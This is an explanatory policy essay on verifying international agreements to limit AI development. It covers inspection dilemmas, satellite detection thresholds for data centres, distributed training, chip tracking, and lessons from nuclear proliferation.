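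Governments may also choose not to monitor AI projects. Bostrom observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be searching hard for promising ones. He expected that once prestigious scientists believed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was near, agencies would start to monitor the relevant groups, and governments might nationalise a project that was making real progress. Carrigan considers this politically naive, particularly because it assumes that technology firms aren't already part of the national security system. His objection matters here because a government that relies on a company for military or economic advantage has good reason to know what the company is doing, but much less reason to restrain it or share that information with other governments.

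How well a state can monitor AI development abroad depends partly on how well the other state can hide it, and strong states tend to be good at both monitoring and hiding. A state with a large intelligence service can also catch foreign spies. It can put chips on a military base, divide them among ordinary commercial sites and stop employees from talking. The third premise therefore better supports the claim that strong states can monitor weak ones than the claim that equals can monitor each other, which an agreement between the main rivals would require.

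This makes a falling barrier somewhat less alarming for the strongest states, because new builders will usually be worse at hiding their projects, although those projects will also be smaller and so harder to detect. The new builders, however, may be unable to check what those states are doing, and they have little reason to accept an agreement that only the strongest states can verify.

Even a clearly visible site gives only a rough idea of its owner's progress. Outsiders overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, for example, and satellite images cannot show improvements in methods. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises this difficulty as an objection to a proposal associated with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, in which states deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. The threat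 works only if states can tell when a project is close. If they misjudge how close it is, they may attack a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous one.

### Why states refuse to be watched

When a rival's own intelligence can't confirm that a state is complying with an agreement, the state can invite inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why arms agreements are rare, because a state could remove that fear by giving the other side enough access. But inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. An agreement has to allow enough access to expose cheating without making the inspected state much more vulnerable, and for some weapons no level of access does both.

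Coe and Vaynman describe this with a model of two states. One could arm itself secretly, and the other could respond with an arms race or a war. If the first state admits no inspectors, an agreement to prevent this can hold only if:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

In each period, λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state's own intelligence detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The attempt costs k. G is what the cheating state gains from success, compared with being caught and punished. S is what the two states together save by keeping the agreement, and δ, which is slightly below 1, discounts future benefits relative to present ones.

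The left side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.1 and S is 2, where 1 is the value of everything in dispute for one period. The agreement can hold when τ is at least 22 per cent if G is 7, and at least 61 per cent if G is 14. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why AI could be unusually hard to control. If a state expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, the reward for cheating is very large, and its rival needs much better monitoring than it would for an ordinary weapon.

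Inspections make violations more likely to be detected, but they may also help the inspecting state in a conflict. That state might then break the agreement to exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had banned weapons.

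Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. But the great powers managed to limit construction of their largest warships, because they could verify those limits through espionage. In the Cold War, too, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help.

The largest data centres resemble those warships because rivals can count them without permission. An agreement on the number or size of these sites should therefore be much easier to reach than one that requires inspectors inside them. This supports the fourth premise, but only while the projects that matter are that large.

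### Why a data centre is harder to inspect than a warship

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare dual-use technologies by two properties, which Daley (2026) applies to AI in *Proving the Negative*. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. A warship's military purpose is obvious, but the same AI chips can train a civilian model one week and analyse intelligence the next. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might come across.

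Missile silos are easy to recognise and have few other uses. Biotechnology is harder to monitor because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. Inspectors therefore have to look closely at things that the state has good reason to hide. Vaynman and Volpe find that states have rarely managed to agree on limits for such technologies.

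AI compute falls between the two. A large cluster is easy to recognise from its power supply and cooling, but an inspector can't tell from its appearance what the chips are doing. The inspector might need chip inventories, records of use and network traffic data to confirm that a training run stayed below a limit. Daley warns that this information could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where it has bottlenecks, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its training.

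Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that technology can make agreements easier or harder to reach, so better technology may not solve the monitoring problem. It helps when it improves what states can already see without permission, since an agreement then exposes nothing new. It also helps if the inspected state can confirm exactly what a sensor collects. For example, a camera with a fixed low resolution might show that a machine is present without revealing how it works. Technology makes agreements harder when it helps states hide things, because inspectors then need more access, or when it gathers more than the agreement requires. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely did some intelligence work, and both governments quietly accepted this.

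AI can improve both monitoring and spying. A system that looks for banned training runs might also infer the timing of a company's experiments from a series of harmless-looking reports. Daley adds that states have to consider what future systems could infer from data that a rival stores today. A state that worries about this will share less information, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance and likely to demand more. Better analysis can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though it helps states detect cheating.

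Cryptographic methods could reduce the conflict by proving that a cluster followed the rules while keeping what it trained secret, but Daley considers it a conjecture that this would work against a determined state. Such a proof also covers only declared chips, so the rival would still have to look for hidden ones. No technique can determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes these numbers as political judgments rather than scientific ones.

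### The United States and China in 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Donald Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

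These steps require very little monitoring, which probably made them easier to take. An incident channel depends on what each side chooses to report, so it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding but would not expose a secret project. The commitment on military decisions would be extremely hard to verify. A satellite can't show whether a person approved a strike, and an inspector with enough access to check would learn a great deal about how the other side commands its forces.

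Daley considers a more ambitious agreement, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on certain chips. The agreement would ban undeclared runs above that limit. Both countries could keep developing AI without being caught by surprise. They would need help from states such as Malaysia, where a developer could otherwise rent chips for an undeclared run.

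Monitors would need to detect an illegal run before the developer copied the finished model for the warning to be useful. The limit would also need regular revision as algorithms improved. Daley thinks both states might want such an agreement if they expect development to continue and doubt that a short lead would last. A state that expects its lead to become decisive would have little reason to warn its rival.

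The two countries also start from very different levels of openness. Outsiders can estimate OpenAI's computing power much more precisely than Huawei's chip output, largely because more information about OpenAI is public. China can therefore learn much about American compute without an agreement, while the United States would gain more from new disclosure rules. China might reasonably ask for something in return, most obviously easier access to chips, which would conflict with American export policy.

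Export controls may also make monitoring harder in the long run. When Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the United States has some influence over the operators, who can see how much computing power the companies use. If the controls push those companies onto Huawei chips inside China, the United States loses that source of information about their projects. It might accept the loss if the controls slow China down enough.

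### The case against an agreement, and the replies

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should not seek arms control for AI. They expect China to sign an agreement and break it, while American courts and agencies would make US companies comply. In their view, China favours international rules because limits would slow the leader and give China time to catch up. They also believe AI cannot be usefully inspected, since the same model can write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help design a protein without any change that an inspector could count.

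Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They also cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, which sometimes helped other states build weapons. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes a related finding from Ted Greenwood in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing military technology that it wanted and was able to pursue. Rather than rely on an agreement, Dodge and Hochberg would have the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise.

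Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can verify every use of a finished model. But a limit on large training runs is easier to verify, because training is a physical activity that keeps many chips in use for weeks. Their own policy also requires the United States to know where advanced chips go. An arms control agreement would need more, since its monitors must also know what the chips are doing. Still, a government that could trace chips well enough to keep them from China would have solved a good part of the verification problem. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current enforcement is far too loose, which is as much a problem for denying China chips as for arms control.

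The Versailles example supports a narrower conclusion than they draw from it. As they acknowledge, the other powers knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond, so better monitoring would not have helped. On detection itself, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the most developed nuclear verification systems, although weaker ones had missed serious violations.

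An agreement can be useful even if some states break it. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons on a huge scale, yet *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the ban probably still reduced the weapons' effect on world affairs, in part because scientists could not openly admit to working on them. This is less reassuring for AI, because if a single secret project could give its owner lasting dominance, compliance by every other state would not make up for it.

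Katzke (2025) disputes the assumption that each state is better off racing. Katzke argues that if superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify a race, the race would also risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. Katzke therefore sees a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will show restraint too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state prefers to race whatever the other does.

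A simple example shows why the difference matters for monitoring. Suppose restraint by both states is worth 4 to each, racing alone is worth 3, a race between them is worth 1 to each, and showing restraint while the other races is worth 0. If a state thinks the other will show restraint with probability p, it expects 4p from restraint and 3p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better once p is above one half, so monitoring can end the race if it makes each state confident enough of the other's restraint. If racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better at every value of p, so confidence would not be enough. Only a credible penalty for cheating could then make restraint worthwhile.

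Dodge and Hochberg find the second case more plausible because they believe China's goals are fundamentally opposed to America's. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what a state could gain by winning and how likely it would be to lose control of what it built. The American and Chinese governments may judge these differently, and an agreement requires both to think that restraint is in their interest.

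Some proposals combine restraint with competition. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends faster work on verification technology and diplomacy, but also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. This is a sensible answer to the claim that Washington must choose between them, because verification takes years to develop and would be needed quickly if both countries came to favor restraint. The combination could still fail politically if China took the effort to extend the lead as proof that the diplomacy was insincere.

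Other proposals would keep control with the states that can already build advanced AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents papers that describe traditional arms control as poorly suited to AGI and suggest alternatives such as an "AI cartel", which would separate military from civilian uses. A cartel is easier to run with two or three members than with twenty, so it would benefit from a high entry barrier. It would also need to offer excluded states something, since they would otherwise have a strong reason to build advanced AI outside it.

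Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes a rule that would make a state's ability to build advanced AI depend on its oversight. An international agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. A rich state with weak oversight would then have to improve it before it could build a large cluster. The rule would work best while the United States and its allies control nearly all exports of advanced chips. If China became a major exporter around 2030 and stayed outside the scheme, a state that failed certification could buy chips from China.

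## What outsiders can detect as the necessary projects shrink

The parties to an agreement that limits AI training need to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under some form of control. Monitors then have to watch the facilities they know about, follow new chips into those facilities, and find undeclared facilities.

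### Why the search for unknown facilities fails first

At a known facility, inspectors can use cameras, power meters and network traffic measurements, and can rerun parts of the declared work to check that the results match. If doubts remain, the operator can switch off the power and let inspectors confirm that it stays off. When the compute needed for a violation falls, the rules cover more facilities and the total cost rises, but each facility is no harder to inspect because inspectors were already checking every chip.

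Monitors could track new AI chips because so few companies make them. They would record each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation, and in the worst case the parties could halt production. Thefts along the way become more serious when a violation requires fewer chips. A state might one day build a secret chip factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be easier to find than the data centre it would supply.

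A state with a hidden facility could pass every inspection of its declared ones, and monitors looking for hidden facilities have no list to start from. The smaller a facility is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and the more buildings monitors have to rule out. If they could track every new chip, they would need to search only once, when the agreement began, but that search would have to cover all the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they focus mostly on known facilities.

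### What gives a data centre away

Investigators can look for the chips' owner or for the building that houses them. Sales records and company documents link about 78 per cent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company, but don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites locates only 15 per cent, although a search that included smaller sites would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is not very reassuring, because the whole Stargate Abilene site has about that many.

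The best clue to the building is its cooling equipment. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for four sizes of facility.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | What is visible from outside | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Fewer than at 10 MW |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centres worldwide, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
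| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus many other buildings |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 data centres, plus millions of US businesses |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. The facility's electricity use is less distinctive, because the 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States can draw an average of 75 MW each, or more than 10,000 MW in total.

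The limit of about 10 MW comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it is unclear whether the program would detect them. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single open-source analysis. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but smaller ones may also be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

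Other methods need more cooperation. Aircraft can take sharper pictures but need access to the airspace, and electricity records must come from the utility. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise must be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspected site but are little use for finding one.

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites are too obscure for it to find and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. These gaps exist even in the United States, where permits and local news are public, and an outsider would have a harder time in a more closed country.

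### How fast a project shrinks below the limit

Suppose a project needs N₀ H100-equivalents today and algorithms improve by a factor of a each year. If the training run takes as long as before, the time until the project needs only N is:

t = ln (N₀ ÷ N) / ln a

The table starts from 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses two values of a from the lower part of the range of estimates.

| H100-equivalents needed | Years if a = 3 | Years if a = 6 |
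|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

A project that any satellite company could photograph today would therefore shrink to near the detection limit in one to two years. A developer willing to train for longer could reach that limit sooner, since a run that takes twice as long needs half as many chips.

The limit also moves, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 1.2 kW each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. A 10 MW building would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents with the site's present mix of chips and about 23,000 with the 2028 mix.

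At Omaha's current efficiency, the project in the example draws 119 MW. If power efficiency keeps improving at the projected rate of about 1.65-fold a year and a is 3, its draw will fall to 10 MW in about 1.5 years instead of 2.1. A state that depends on Huawei has to build a larger and more visible site for the same work, because 10 MW supports only about 4,800 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site.

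Some final training runs are already small enough to fit on 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine and a half months, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that. The leading developers are easy to detect mainly because they have so many other chips for running experiments and serving customers. A state that already had the methods and wanted one model for its own use would need far fewer chips.

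### The thresholds that treaties would have to enforce

Koopmanschap and Barten also collected the limits in four agreements proposed in 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The last column below shows how long a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation would take to reach the banned amount of training. A cluster of that size is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

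| Proposal | Bans training above | Monitors or licenses clusters above | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 100 H100s | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | 8 years |

Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban those above roughly 100,000. Satellites could help enforce both bans today. Scher and colleagues' rule covers clusters about 600 times smaller than the smallest that satellites can detect, so monitors would depend on records, inspectors and informants to find them.

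Looser limits are easier to enforce but become obsolete sooner. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year (a = 3), a developer could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP model with 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six years. A treaty that banned only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would allow this, while one that started at 10²⁴ would still have some margin. The parties therefore have to choose between a limit they can verify by satellite and one that will still be useful in a few years.

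### When the training is spread over many sites

All of this assumes that a project's chips are in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to train without a single large site. A large company can link several of its own data centres, or many participants can pool their chips over the internet.

The obstacle to training a model across distant sites is communication. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own examples, and after every step the groups combine their corrections to the model's parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with a typical home connection, each exchange for a model as large as DeepSeek's V3 would take about eight days, and the full training about 5,000 years. Newer methods let each site complete up to 500 steps before sharing anything, with only a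 small loss of quality. Developers also compress what they send by rounding the numbers or leaving out the least important ones.

When large companies spread training across their own sites, they do little to hide the project. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, which would average more than 800 MW each. Outsiders could see all of these sites but might still underestimate the largest training run if they assumed that each site worked alone.

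Training over the internet is harder to see but much smaller in scale. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports the largest such run up to March 2026, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Participants could join and leave freely, and they compressed their updates more than 146-fold. The model performed about as well as models of similar scale trained in ordinary data centres. But 1,000 H100s in one building could have done the same training in two weeks, and that building would already be below the detection limit.

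Later work in 2026 addressed the remaining obstacles. *Agora* (2026) presents a system that divides the model itself among different kinds of graphics processors, so no participant needs enough memory for all of it. The system also cuts the data passed between processors about a hundredfold. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), from October, still lists slow machines, network delays and the difficulty of keeping very long runs stable as problems for training across institutions.

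Epoch AI thinks that training frontier models over the internet is technically feasible, but that organisers probably won't gather enough chips to do it this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest internet training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest ordinary ones. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, internet runs would catch up in roughly five years. Covenant-72B was no larger than the runs Epoch AI had already counted, so it is weak evidence that the growth is continuing. As an example of what volunteers can achieve, Epoch AI cites Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers. At its peak, it could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as it took to train GPT-4.

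A government with several medium-sized data centres seems a more serious problem for monitors than volunteers do. Splitting the work across eight sites reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the compute, according to research that Epoch AI cites. Eight linked sites with 9,000 H100-equivalents each would therefore match a single cluster of 48,000, although each is below the detection limit. Monitors who find one site may dismiss it as too small to matter.

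Barnett suggests that an agreement could limit the total memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it. He also suggests lowering the cluster size at which monitoring begins, which would mean more intrusive checks, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns. He thinks a competent developer might be able to defeat the traffic checks.

### Following the chips instead of the buildings

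A register of chips works no matter how many buildings they are in. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that each AI chip have a recorded owner and location from its manufacture to its destruction. Inspectors would then ask to see a random sample. If a share s of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is:

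1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors must check about 3 ÷ s chips, where s is the share of registered chips that are missing. If the register lists 20 million chips and 10,000 have gone to a secret site, they must check about 6,000, which is a lot of work but possible. If only 1,000 are missing, they must check 60,000, and if 100 are missing, 600,000. Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip tracking much less sensitive to the size of a violation than the search for buildings. That is true if the system follows every chip continuously, but spot checks become less likely to detect a violation as projects shrink. Baker and colleagues warn that with sampling, it can be hard to tell small violations from statistical noise.

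Chips that can report their own location would reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres and could be in Johor but not in China. The check can't identify the building or what the chip is doing. Ansari (2026) judges in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a software version could be ready fairly soon, while a version built into the hardware needs more research.

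Existing chips are the main gap in detection, because a new register would start with the chips that owners declare, and there are no reliable records of smuggled ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, enough for dozens of clusters at the detection limit. These chips will wear out, but by then a project may need far fewer of them.

### Several weak checks or one strong one

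Once monitors have found the chips, they still have to establish what they are being used for. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do so, which they call layers:

- security features inside the AI chips that record what they run;
- devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, combined with reruns of declared work;
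- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence services.

The proposals use satellite images only as a supplement. They cover only activity that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly because checks on smaller users would intrude on ordinary research and business.

The technical layers are the least ready. Chips with weak security would need replacing, which would cost $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each. External devices avoid the need to replace chips, but monitors might need one for every AI chip. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so states could start with them.

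Large projects employ many people who could report a violation, which makes staff a good source of information. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 per cent. For a team of 30, it would be 26 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because real employees influence one another and a government can choose loyal ones. Teams will also get smaller as AI takes over more of the work. Satellites, spot checks and whistleblowers all become less effective as projects shrink, so these layers of detection are less independent than they look.

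Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: distributed training works with almost no loss, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work that an agreement may have to cover.

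In one scheme from Harack and colleagues, special network equipment produces a short digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a group of chips. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the data, but if the owner later substitutes different data, it won't match. The two states also build and guard a data centre together, where neither can see the other's data. The owner submits the original data there, the computer checks it against the fingerprint and runs the agreed tests, and the other state learns only whether the owner passed. Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop and install this kind of external equipment in perhaps as little as several months, but they acknowledge open questions about its cost and large-scale use.

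Harack and colleagues' optimism is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's pessimism because the two papers concentrate on different tasks. The fingerprints cover only declared data centres. To find undeclared ones, Harack and colleagues rely largely on satellites, intelligence services and chip tracking. Their assumption about distributed training means that small data centres, which outsiders have the most trouble finding, need monitoring too. They also trust staff less than Baker and colleagues do, and would not let an agreement depend on whistleblowers and interviews alone.

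The time needed to develop and deploy monitoring hardware may be the bigger problem. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as counters inside chips that record how much they compute, are the least developed. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. If the compute a project needs falls threefold each year (a = 3), one that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 240 after 5.5 years and 15 after eight.

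Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think verification should focus on the frontier, so that governments understand each new capability and can prepare defences before it spreads.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett asks whether governments could still stop or slow AI development if they decided to. The arrangement he has in mind would ban training above a threshold, move all but small clusters into monitored data centres, and restrict research that undermines the threshold. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous. He lists 15 developments that would make this harder and classifies them by how easily governments could reverse them.

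| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Operators defeat the monitoring of known chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse verification; states fail to deter violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training advances; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make cooperation harder |
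| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less compute; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can operate without people |

Most of the political losses are reversible, since a government that refuses inspectors this year may admit them after a frightening accident, but nobody can withdraw a published method. Some developments also make others worse. For instance, untracked chips become more useful as algorithms improve and developers learn to link small clusters.

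Barnett thinks an agreement could now start with the United States and China, each bringing in its allies. If more countries became important developers, or fewer sided with either power, the two could no longer bring about such an agreement by themselves.

Nobody knows where the point of no return is. A government can't tell in advance how many untracked chips are too many or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, with measures that he considers fairly cheap:

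- find existing stocks of AI chips, and require new chips to confirm their location in order to work;
- sell fewer chips to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead;
- use export controls to keep chipmaking concentrated;
- pay for research on ways to monitor chips;
- require developers to report their models' capabilities, and perhaps station inspectors with them;
- exchange information with China on the location of large data centres and on what each side's models can do.

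Location checks on new chips are the most urgent measure, because each year's sales add millions of chips that nobody can trace later. The Chip Security Act, now before the US Congress, would require some of these checks.

Nothing on Barnett's list of recommendations for today would slow algorithmic progress, though he rates its continuation as almost impossible to reverse. Better tracking would let governments find smaller clusters, but the clusters they need to find would keep shrinking as algorithms improve. He leaves limits on research to the agreement itself, and says an agreement meant to last more than a few months would probably need them.

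### What monitoring would cost

Any system that records what chips are doing also collects information about their users. In cooperative tests, software identified AI training 95 per cent of the time from signals such as power use and network traffic. A regulator could use the same data to learn about a company's plans or a laboratory's unpublished work. Technology like Harack and colleagues' fingerprints reduces the problem, but Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. The conflict between them gets worse as the threshold falls, because a rule for clusters of 100,000 chips affects a few companies, while a rule for 16 chips affects universities, hospitals and small firms.

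Sovereignty is a harder objection for states that import their chips. If a chip stops working unless a foreign authority confirms its location, that authority can shut down a country's AI in a dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI inspections, has no comparable power over nuclear reactors. A group of governments could share that power, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail. Barnett's proposal to steer small buyers towards the cloud would keep chips where monitors can see them, but it would also keep many states dependent on American companies.

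Governments could also abuse these tools at home. An oppressive government could use a register of chips to see which groups have the means to build their own AI. Established companies might support strict licensing to keep out competitors. Baker and colleagues propose restricting monitoring to very large users and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

The scholar Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites as the strongest sceptic, goes further. He argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so a state could govern it only by controlling computing in general, which he considers unrealistic. This is a good argument against permanently banning a fixed capability, because small clusters will eventually be able to reach it. It is much weaker against rules for the frontier, as long as frontier training requires large numbers of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers.

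Limits on research would be the most intrusive measure. Because many algorithmic advances need only a few chips to develop, governments would have to monitor people as well as hardware. Barnett suggests that officials track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks it helps that few people can advance the frontier, but they could move to a country that refuses to take part, and AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. Dangerous work is also hard to separate from useful work, since a method that makes training cheaper helps a hospital as much as a weapons laboratory. The benefit might not last long either. If restrictions cut algorithmic progress from sixfold to threefold a year, the project in the example would take about ten months longer to shrink from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000.

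## What nuclear proliferation shows about falling barriers

The first nuclear weapons took an industrial effort comparable to the largest AI projects today. Within about twenty years, a cheaper method had begun to make the hardest step feasible for many more states. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons now. The history of nuclear weapons is the best available test of whether many states will build a dangerous technology once they can.

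### From Oak Ridge to a plant the size of a cafeteria

Producing the explosive material is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A state can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of atom) that weapons need in high concentration. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1 per cent heavier. Enrichment has to separate the two by that small difference in weight.

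The United States built a gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium for the Manhattan Project, its wartime nuclear weapons programme. Compressors pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules passed through slightly faster. The plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). The whole project took 0.4 per cent of US economic output, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The same share today would be about $120 billion, or the price of three or four data centres like New Carlisle.

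The United States tested its first nuclear weapon in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Even in those years the barrier was lower than experts believed. According to the magazine Asterisk, a 1949 US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet weapon. The Soviet Union tested one just months after the report.

Gas centrifuges then lowered the barrier much further. A centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. Engineers connect many centrifuges in series to reach high enrichment. The table compares the two methods using figures from Wood and colleagues and from Kemp.

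| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Separation factor of one stage (1 means no separation) | At most 1.004 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Power used per square metre of plant | 10,000 watts | 160 watts |
| Example | Oak Ridge in 1945 | A plant that makes enough for one bomb a year |
| Staff | 12,000 | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Size | 44 acres | A high-school cafeteria |
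| Power supply | Nearly three times Detroit's consumption | One diesel generator |

In 2014, Kemp estimated that the small plant could cost as little as $20 million. Comparing it with Oak Ridge overstates the gain in efficiency, because Oak Ridge produced far more material, but a state that wants its first weapon doesn't need a plant like Oak Ridge.

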